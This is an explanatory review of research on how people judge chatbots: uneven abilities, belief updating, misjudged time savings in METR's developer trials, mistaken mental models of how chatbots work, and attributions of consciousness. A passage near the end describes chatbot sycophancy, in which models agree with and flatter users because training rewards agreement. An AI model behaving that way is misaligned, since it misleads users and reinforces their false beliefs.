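That result weakens the case for projection without refuting it. People's stated expectations of AI fell slightly more after failures on simple diagrams, even though their bids hardly differed. The failures also followed an obvious pattern. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people accept a tool with strange limits as long as the limits are clear, as they do with a calculator that can multiply huge numbers but can't write a sentence. Chatbots' limits are seldom that clear. *A Model of Artificial Jagged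 Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes models that answer one request correctly and give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Such a model can be hard to use well even if it is good on average.

Anthis and colleagues also found a hint that familiarity with AI helps. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five failures on simple diagrams bid less than those who had seen five failures on complex ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. The analysis was exploratory, and following news about AI is not the same as using it.

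The second experiment, in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), tested whether people keep separate judgements for separate tasks. The 240 participants worked with one simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. They did ten rounds of each task in random order. After every round, they saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

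People's estimates spilled over from one task to the next. Someone who rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any spillover as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since one system did all three tasks, and a system that is good at one thing may well be better than average at another. In this experiment, though, the spillover misled people, and they corrected it slowly. After each answer they adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required given their own starting beliefs.

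This result fits with the finding that a single answer usually doesn't change how well people expect a model to do on unrelated questions. One answer about a sitcom doesn't affect what they expect of its arithmetic, but ten answers about grammar can give them a general impression of how good the model is.

There is less evidence that an obvious mistake makes people ignore the AI's next suggestion. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants changed their estimates in response to the AI's advice 10.7% of the time just after a mistake that seemed obvious to them, and 22.0% of the time otherwise. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between participants, some of whom rarely changed their minds. Expectations formed before use may matter more. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a 2026 study that asked people about their performance with a chatbot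 before and after they used it, concludes that users' evaluations reflect their expectations more than their performance.

### Does uneven ability still mislead people?

Models fail fewer easy tasks than they did in 2023, but in 2026 people were still finding easy tasks that they failed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for humans. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) describes a man who needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. August (2026) found that, as of July, models able to work for hours on finding security flaws were terrible at jigsaw puzzles. Newer models may already handle some of these tasks.

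The remaining gaps mislead people more if AI still fails at tasks that humans get right. If its failures shifted to tasks that people also find hard, people could reasonably assume that what is hard for them is hard for AI. There is some evidence for this shift in science, where *SciPredict* (2026) reports that models predicted experimental results better when human experts had rated the prediction as less difficult. But The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* cites a study in which adding irrelevant details to simple word problems made several models do much worse.

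Rarer failures could also change the kind of mistake people make. If a chatbot fails one easy question in five, 89% of people who ask it ten easy questions will see at least one failure. If it fails one in a hundred, only about 10% will. Those few may wrongly dismiss the chatbot, while the other 90% will have seen no sign of weakness. Two people with equal experience of the same chatbot could then hold opposite views because of luck. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory similarly predicts that as AI improves, people who judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans will first adopt AI too late and then use it even for tasks that humans do better.

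Anthis and colleagues, like Biswas and colleagues, chose where their simulated AI would fail, so their experiments can't show how well people predict the failures of current models. A direct test would repeat the maths experiment with a frontier model and a mix of tasks on which it still fails. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that even researchers, after seeing a model answer as a person would, may wrongly expect it to handle related tasks as a person would. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose that developers measure and describe each model's uneven abilities. Users could then learn about weaknesses they would be unlikely to find by asking a few questions themselves.

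## Do users get better with practice, and can they tell?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes, but some people have used chatbots for years. Researchers have found good evidence that frequent users recognise AI writing, and some evidence that they get better results from chatbots. But people often misjudge how much AI helps them, and using it more doesn't seem to correct that.

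### Recognising AI-written text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine freelancers to read articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half of each batch of 60 articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four of the readers rarely or never used AI for writing, and five used it often. The table shows their results on the first batch, for which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the AI articles.

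| Average result | Rarely or never used AI for writing | Often used AI for writing |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles they identified as AI | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles they mistook for AI | 52% | 4% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The inexperienced readers did about as well as chance, but they were almost as confident as the frequent users. The frequent users then read four more batches, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

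Frequent users knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", while inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. Inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, though people make more mistakes.

Cues that people learn from one model can fail on the next. One frequent user identified at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches. The AI articles in the fourth batch came from o1-Pro, which OpenAI released during the study, and this user identified only 17% of them. The user had treated slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. For the last batch, the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid the signs of AI writing that frequent users had said they looked for. The same user missed every AI article, although the other four frequent users still caught at least 87%.

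Nine people is a small sample, and the researchers didn't choose them at random. One of the first five readers did almost perfectly, so the researchers recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Practice may have taught these people to spot AI writing, or they may have been unusually careful readers to begin with. The study also didn't examine whether they could spot a chatbot's mistakes, which is a different skill from spotting its style.

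### Getting better results

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compared newer and longer-term users on a much larger scale (Anthropic, 2026). It sampled conversations from one week in February 2026 and had Claude judge whether each had succeeded. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. They also went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand it a task and just take the result.

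Long-standing users might do better than newer ones only because they ask for different things. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

That fits the idea that people learn by doing, but Anthropic also points to selection effects. Early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of new users succeed in 60% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 70%, and nobody improves. New users then average 65%. If everyone in the weaker half quits within six months, the remaining users average 70%, which is 5 points higher. To rule this out, researchers would have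 to follow the same people from the day they signed up.

The results are also uncertain because Claude judged success from the conversation alone. It could have counted a wrong answer as a success if the user accepted it with thanks.

The same data suggest that users have some idea of which tasks need a stronger system. Paying customers could choose between several Claude models. They used Opus, the most capable class, for 55% of computing tasks but only 45% of educational ones. On average, they also chose Opus more often for higher-paid kinds of work. But Opus uses up a customer's allowance faster, so people may have been saving it for work they cared about.

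### Noticing wrong answers

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and users and non-users said so at similar rates. After the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes and how familiar they felt with AI, use made no clear difference to whether they expected frequent mistakes. Using AI is one way to become familiar with it, so that adjustment may hide part of the effect of use. People who called themselves very familiar with AI had 2.6 times the odds of expecting frequent mistakes, compared with people who did not know it. People who were very concerned about AI had 4.6 times the odds, compared with those who weren't concerned.

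Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking AI output, 75% said they checked it at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the results, which is how automation bias can develop. Another 11% checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, an approach that misses plausible mistakes.

People are much worse at telling whether a particular answer is right. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month, also in May 2025. In the previous 30 days, 81% had noticed a false or inaccurate answer from a chatbot. Ninety-five per cent were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of chatbots' answers, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always checked the answers.

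The researchers then tested that ability on 5,151 other regular users. Each person spent at least 30 seconds reading a chatbot's answer to one question, about a physics problem, the dose of a blood pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. Half the answers were wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering the plant every day and putting it in direct sunlight, and another gave a starting dose five times too high. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated the correct answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63.

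When the researchers then told people whether the answer was right, the gap in trust between right and wrong answers, which had been very small, grew more than twentyfold. So people cared about accuracy but couldn't judge it themselves. In real life, many of them would probably have looked up a drug dose, and the questions in the study were not their own. Even so, the result suggests that regular use had not taught people to recognise a wrong answer by reading it.

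People who miss a chatbot's mistakes will think it is better than it is, as the pharmacy technician did with her machine once she stopped checking every bottle. Some of the 19% in the survey who said they had received no wrong answers may have received some without noticing.

Asking a chatbot to explain itself in more detail may make users more confident in its answers without helping them judge whether those answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely it was that a model's answers were correct. People who read the model's standard explanations were overconfident in its multiple-choice answers. Confidence scores taken from the model itself matched its accuracy much more closely, so the explanations left out information that would have helped. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*,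 a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports that longer explanations made the 301 participants in that study more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

### Judging one's own work with AI

People also misjudge how well they have done with a chatbot's help. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once before answering each problem. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI.

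They also had little sense of which answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, there was about a 62% chance that the person had been more confident in the right one, compared with 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

Working with ChatGPT seems to have made people's view of it less accurate. Before they started, participants estimated on average that ChatGPT would solve 16.5 of the 20 problems on its own, and afterwards they estimated 17.7. It averaged 13.65 in 100 test runs. The average estimates call for some caution, because the answers vary so widely that a few people must have entered numbers above 20. But estimates also rose in groups whose answers varied less. Participants had seen ChatGPT work on 20 problems, but nobody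 had told them which answers were right.

The second experiment, with 452 people, had a group who worked without AI. The researchers also promised extra pay for accurate estimates.

| Average out of 20 | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

People overestimated their scores by about the same amount with or without AI, so this experiment doesn't show that AI made them more overconfident. It shows that AI improved their scores but not their judgement of those scores. Offering them money didn't remove the error either.

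In the first experiment, participants rated their own AI literacy, meaning their knowledge of how AI works and their skill in using and assessing it, in a 31-item questionnaire. Those who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their test scores by more, which was the finding that drew the most attention. The correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people in how much they overestimated. The questionnaire also covered practical use and critical appraisal of AI, and neither was clearly related to the size of the error. The correlation may reflect self-flattery more than knowledge, because people who overrate their understanding of AI may also overrate their test scores.

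Using AI can also weaken the skill people need to check it. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Those who practised with a tutor based on GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version of the tutor that made students work through their reasoning before it revealed answers greatly reduced the harm. Radiologists who knew more about mammograms were better at resisting wrong suggestions, and the same probably applies to students checking a chatbot's algebra. A student who relies on a chatbot for algebra for a year may become more practised at using it but less able to catch its errors.

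### Misjudging the time saved

Many people use chatbots to save time, but they aren't good at judging how much they save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on tasks that take less than five minutes. The easiest included adding 27 to 56 and finding another word for "enjoy". In one experiment, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them, either alone or with GPT-4o. The three experiments had 2,691 participants in total, counting twice the 307 people who both predicted the times and did the tasks.

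| Average seconds per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People predicted their speed without AI quite well, but thought that working with AI would take half as long as it did. AI saved them only a little time, and that saving may have been due to chance. On the easiest tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it, mainly because of the time spent writing or pasting a request.

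Inexperience with AI might explain the mistaken predictions, so Yu and colleagues tested whether using it would correct them. They randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with AI available if they wanted it. People who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Most people correctly thought that working alone was faster, but those who had started with AI agreed less strongly than those who had started alone, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

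Random assignment rules out a selection effect, but the change in belief was small, the researchers measured it within minutes, and two tasks are not much experience. People may also have kept using AI out of habit and then justified it. The study doesn't cover long tasks, on which AI can save hours.

### Timing software developers

Software developers are some of the heaviest users of AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, timed 16 of them working on open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they were going to do anyway, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them roughly 20% faster.

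This trial ran from February to June 2025, and developers' tools have improved a lot since then. METR (2026) reported early results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many of these developers were using agents to write code.

| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
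| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer ranges include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures. Some developers refused to take part because the trial would make them do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably helped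 developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much more.

So the belief that AI makes developers faster was wrong for the original group in early 2025 and probably right a year later. That doesn't mean developers had become better judges. Someone who always believes AI saves time will be right once the tools are good enough, without having learned anything.

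Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. On average, they had used AI for programming for 19 months. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Their estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question.

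METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of eight. She built it eight times as fast, but if she would never have spent eight hours on it, AI didn't save her seven hours of work. METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

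Heavier users and people with longer experience of AI tools reported larger gains in value. The survey can't tell us why. Practice may help people get more out of AI, people who get more out of it may use it more, or use may inflate their estimates, as it did slightly in the experiment with easy tasks. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR offers four possible explanations:

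- They knew that developers in the earlier trial had overestimated AI's help, so they lowered their own estimates to something closer to the truth.
- They knew about that result but gave it too much weight, and ended up with estimates that were too low.
- They do different work from the other respondents, and AI helps less with it.
- They have less freedom to switch to the tasks on which AI helps most.

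METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, reading about one careful measurement improved its staff's judgement more than their own daily use of AI did. But METR did not measure anyone's true gains, so there is no way to check the staff's low estimates. The respondents were also far from a random sample, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

### Why practice teaches some things and not others

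People in these studies did well only when ordinary use had shown them whether they were right. The table lists the kind of feedback each judgement requires.

| Judgement | What would reveal a mistake | Does ordinary use supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI write this text? | Finding out who wrote it | Often: users know which texts they asked a chatbot to write |
| Is this answer right? | Testing it or looking it up | Quickly for code that won't run, seldom for advice |
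| How well did I do with AI's help? | A marked result | Rarely outside school or a test |
| How much time did AI save? | Timing similar tasks with and without AI | Almost never |

Russell and colleagues never told the frequent users which articles they had got wrong, so these users may have learned to spot AI writing from their own use of chatbots. Every time someone asks a chatbot for a paragraph, they see an example of AI writing and know where it came from. After a few hundred examples, they may recognise the style elsewhere. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A good test would randomly assign some people to write with a chatbot for a month, then compare their improvement at spotting AI text with that of a group that hadn't.

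A developer whose program crashes learns within seconds that the code is wrong. But a developer who finishes a job with AI in three hours never sees how long it would have taken without it. In Hogarth's terms, the environment is kind for judging the code and wicked for judging the time saved. A user can therefore get steadily better at working with AI while remaining wrong about how much it helps.

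The experiments that controlled feedback support this explanation. Students who learned the correct answer after each question came to doubt a bad AI adviser, while those who didn't kept following its wrong advice. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, trust depended heavily on accuracy once people knew which answers were accurate. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from Aalto University, quotes Fernandes as saying of current AI tools that "we are not learning about our mistakes". *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) also lists lack of feedback and a poor understanding of AI's limits among the reasons AI users evaluate themselves poorly.

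Feedback doesn't always work, though. Koch describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement rose and fell with the confidence an AI expressed, even after they had stopped using it. Telling them immediately how they had done reduced this effect but did not remove it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people took a six-question test and predicted their scores. One group had received feedback meant to make them more aware of their own thinking, but they predicted their scores no more accurately than people who had used AI without this feedback. Both groups underestimated their scores by about half a question, so people don't always overestimate themselves after using AI.

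The source of the feedback matters too. The scoping review cites research linking over-reliance on AI to false confidence from immediate feedback. If a student asks a chatbot to mark an essay it helped write, the chatbot replies within seconds but may repeat its own mistakes. A teacher takes longer but is more likely to catch them.

People can sometimes create the feedback that ordinary use doesn't provide. Someone who writes a similar report every week could toss a coin to decide whether to use AI, guess how long the report will take, and time it. After 20 weeks they would have a rough measure of how much AI changes their speed and of how accurate their guesses were. This would be a small version of METR's trial and would share its weakness, because they would have to write about half the reports without AI.

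## Does using a chatbot teach people how it works?

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that ordinary use teaches people little about how chatbots work. Few drivers need to understand a gearbox, but how a chatbot produces an answer affects how far anyone should believe it. An hour or two of building a simple model may teach people more than ordinary use does.

### Useful but wrong

Psychologists call a person's working idea of a system a mental model. Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, describes watching people think aloud while doing sums on pocket calculators. They had all used calculators before, yet they pressed the clear button several times before each problem on every calculator, even though only the simplest kind needed it. One woman wrote down partial results instead of storing them in the calculator's memory because she was afraid of accidentally erasing it.

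Norman concludes that a mental model has to work but doesn't have to be accurate, and that people adjust it until it gives them a usable result. Use therefore corrects only the errors that prevent a usable result. An extra button press does no harm, so nothing prompts people to find out whether it's necessary.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains how a chatbot answers a question. The chatbot first combines its maker's instructions, the conversation so far and anything it has retrieved, such as web pages, into one block of text. From that text, its language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A rule then picks one, often with some randomness. The chatbot adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

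Many people wrongly believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, though this belief fits most of what they see when they use one.

| What the user sees | If the chatbot looked answers up | If it generates them token by token |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer to a common question | Expected | Expected |
| A different answer to the same question | Surprising | Expected when the model is unsure |
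| A reference to a book that doesn't exist | Surprising | Expected now and then |

A correct answer doesn't show whether a chatbot looked it up in a database or generated it from probabilities, and the more revealing cases are easy to miss. Suppose a model gives the right date of an obscure battle a probability of 40% and two wrong dates 35% and 25%. Someone who asks in three separate conversations has an 88% chance of seeing at least two different dates, but someone who asks once sees a single date in fluent prose. Even a person who finds that a chatbot has invented a book can go on believing in the database by deciding that it contains a mistake.

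### What people think chatbots do

Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. When asked what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question, 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses and 6% thought a human wrote the answer. The two most common replies were about as common among regular users as in the whole sample.

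| What the chatbot does | All adults | Regular AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | 44% |
| Guesses which words should come next | 28% | 27% |

Users also did no better on "hallucination", the usual term for a model's invented facts; 49% knew what it meant, compared with 52% of non-users. That question partly tests vocabulary, since most people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues knew that AI makes mistakes.

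Frequent users did better on the question of how AI learns to write. In the whole sample, 39% correctly said it reads huge amounts of text, while a third thought programmers had written rules for it. College graduates and the youngest adults also did better. A chatbot doesn't show its users how its developers trained it, so frequent users may have learned this elsewhere or known it before they started using chatbots.

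The survey's "correct" answer is incomplete too. Lin counts "just autocomplete" as another misconception, because predicting the next token is only one step in a product that may also search the web and run other software. Someone who has watched a chatbot list the web pages it consulted has some reason to choose the database answer, but is still wrong that the chatbot finds an exact answer, because the model writes new text from the search results and can misreport them. The 45% therefore probably includes both people who are nearly right and people who are badly wrong.

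People may also have no clear theory of how chatbots work until a questionnaire offers them one. In *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers*, Aji, Amriani and colleagues (2026) asked teachers to explain in their own words what ChatGPT does after receiving an instruction. Of the 130 responses they analysed, 21.5% described a search of the internet or a database, and 69.2% said little more than that ChatGPT processes the instruction and replies. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees in the United States and India also lacked words for what chatbots do, so they said that chatbots "think" and "read".

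Some evidence suggests that experience helps when a chatbot behaves oddly. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites research by Rapp and colleagues in which heavy users and people with a computer science background treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model was acting on its own, which unsettled them and made some afraid of AI in general. Because some of the first group had a computer science background, the difference may be due as much to training as to chatbot use.

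### Do frequent users see a mind?

Most people in a study by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, and those who used such tools more often were more likely to do so, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. We would expect the opposite if use made chatbots seem more like machines. Use may create the impression of consciousness, but people who find a chatbot lifelike may also use it more because they enjoy talking to it.

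Attributing "some consciousness" to ChatGPT can mean very little. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked people to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100. Someone nearly certain that ChatGPT feels nothing might still choose 5. According to Live Science, the researchers also said that non-experts don't understand consciousness as a neuroscientist would.

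People's answers are more cautious when they are asked for a probability. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as perceiving things, or feeling them as pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. The table shows the median answers.

| Chance that some AI system has subjective experience | AI researchers | US adults |
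|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The public's forecasts were close to those of AI researchers. Nobody knows whether either group is right, because scientists don't agree on how to detect subjective experience. The groups differed more on which tasks require it. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book, while most researchers thought it unnecessary for every task on the list. The public's view could explain why people who use chatbots more tend to attribute more consciousness to them. Someone who thinks only a being with feelings could write a moving story has a reason to conclude that a chatbot has feelings after seeing it write one.

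Technical knowledge doesn't always prevent people from concluding that a chatbot is sentient. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review, describes a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions and morality. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim.

What people hear about chatbots also matters. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental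 capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

| Average rating out of 7 | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The effect is modest, and even the companion group gave low ratings for emotional capacities. But a few minutes of video changed how people saw the technology, and Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in 604 new participants nine months later. The machine and tool videos didn't lower the ratings compared with no video. Watching any of the three made people surer of their ratings. A company that markets its chatbot as a friend gives its users a message similar to the companion video's every day.

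In the second experiment, participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot, some of whose answers contradicted themselves. One answer said that divers could visit a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on contradictory answers. Knowing roughly how a chatbot works may therefore make people more alert to this kind of mistake, at least when they have just heard the explanation.

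### Knowledge and enthusiasm

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups to predict how understanding AI relates to using it. Between 64% and 74% of each group expected people who understand AI better to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

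Tully and colleagues found the reverse in most of their seven studies. They tested people's knowledge of AI rather than asking them to rate it themselves. In one study, people with lower scores reported using AI more over the previous six months. Knowledge of AI helped predict use even after the researchers controlled for general knowledge and readiness to adopt new technology.

Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who believes that judging a joke takes a sense of humour will be awed by an AI that predicts which jokes people will find funny, but less so if they know that it matches patterns in past ratings. If this is right, the effect should depend on the task, and it did. When the tasks did not seem to require human qualities, people with higher AI literacy were keener on AI. Overall, though, people who knew less tended to think AI less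 capable and less ethical, and they feared it more.

These results are evidence against treating use as a sign of understanding, but they don't show that people learn nothing from it. If people who know little about AI use it more from the start, they could learn a little from it and still score below better-informed people who rarely use it.

### What chatbots tell people about themselves

A user might ask the chatbot how it works. The model generates that reply the same way as any other, and Lin's account of these systems suggests why it can be unreliable. Developers fix the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, and then build a product around it. They can later add features such as web search without changing the weights. Unless the developers' instructions describe those features, the model may deny an ability the product has or claim one it lacks.

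Memory is a good example. Lin distinguishes the patterns stored in the weights, the text of the current conversation, and outside records such as saved notes. Suppose a woman mentions her nut allergy and the chatbot replies that it will remember. The weights don't change as she types, so a new conversation next week will reflect the allergy only if the product saved a note and retrieves it. The chatbot's reply doesn't show whether that will happen, but she can check the settings or ask for a recipe next week.

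People do give weight to a chatbot's explanations of its advice. In the estimation experiment that In-Mind describes, people followed ChatGPT's advice more closely when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one.

A chatbot's tone can also mislead. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) gave children a chatbot-building tool with one control for how confident the chatbot sounds and a separate bar showing how confident the model is in its answer, so that children would notice when the two differed. Ordinary users usually don't see such a bar and have only the tone to judge by.

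Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This is likely because, after a model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. If the raters like answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement. Developers can influence this tendency, and the children's tool had a control for it. At the lowest setting, the chatbot gave way when the user disagreed, while at the highest it kept to its answer until the user showed it a source that contradicted it.

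Some users know that chatbots can be sycophantic. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta et al., 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, in August and September 2026 about asking chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Sycophancy was among the reasons LGBTQ+ participants gave for using chatbots less. Others thought that chatbots might be less biased than the people around them. They may be right, but a chatbot that agreed with everyone would give the same impression. People who know that chatbots flatter users may still miss the flattery in a reply about their own quarrel.

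Sycophancy could also reinforce a false idea of how chatbots work. Suppose a man believes that his chatbot checks every answer against a database, and he asks it to confirm this. If it agrees, he will be more confident in his false belief and feel that he has tested it.

### Teaching and building

People can also learn how a chatbot works by making a small one. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes a homework exercise in which first-year students in a Finnish computing course trained a tiny language model in a web browser. The students chose the training text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and watched the output turn from random characters into readable sentences within minutes. Before and after the homework, 162 students explained why language models sometimes produce false or strange text, a subject the course had not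 yet covered.

Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that a model makes errors because its web search fails or because it translates badly from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from students learning from each other or looking up the question after the first test. The students had also just done homework on training data, which would bring it to mind. Many wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short, which was true of their own models but does not explain well the errors of a commercial chatbot trained on a vast amount of text.

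Ozturk and colleagues studied 115 children and teenagers who built chatbots in workshops by writing rules for existing models and adjusting their tone. The older ones, 24 aged 10 to 13 and 15 aged 14 to 18, took surveys before and after. In both age groups, their ratings of how well they understood AI and its invented answers rose clearly. Such self-ratings are weak evidence of learning, because Fernandes and colleagues found that people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their test scores by more. The children's agreement with the statement "I sometimes treat AI chatbots as if they have human feelings or thoughts" also rose slightly, though this may be chance.

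The workshops may also have taught the children one false lesson, that clear instructions prevent all of a chatbot's mistakes. To make sure the children saw mistakes, the tool rewrote some of the chatbot's replies into fluent falsehoods whenever it rated a child's instructions as vague, and stopped once the instructions were good enough. Clear instructions can reduce a real chatbot's mistakes, but they don't eliminate them.

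Building chatbots let children see design choices that ordinary users never see. Ozturk and colleagues cite earlier work by Druga and Ko, in which children who trained their own models became more sceptical of what devices can do and gave programmers more of the credit for how the devices behave. In the 2026 workshops, one middle schooler built a chatbot to give wrong answers and set its confidence to high. The same child gave a schoolwork chatbot medium confidence so that it would accept corrections.

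## Do people judge the most advanced AI by the products they know?

Most people encounter AI as a free chatbot or as a summary above their search results. The most capable systems are agents, paid versions and models that the public can't use. Forecasts from the past two years suggest that the public underestimated how fast AI would improve. Researchers have hardly tested whether using chatbots makes that error smaller or larger.

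### Which products people use

In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which chatbots they ever use. In March, Ipsos (2026), working with the research group Epoch AI, asked 2,021 adults which AI services they had used in the past week.

| Product | Ever use it (February) | Used it in the past week (March) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% |
| Google Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17% | 11% |
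| Meta AI | 14% | 8% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |

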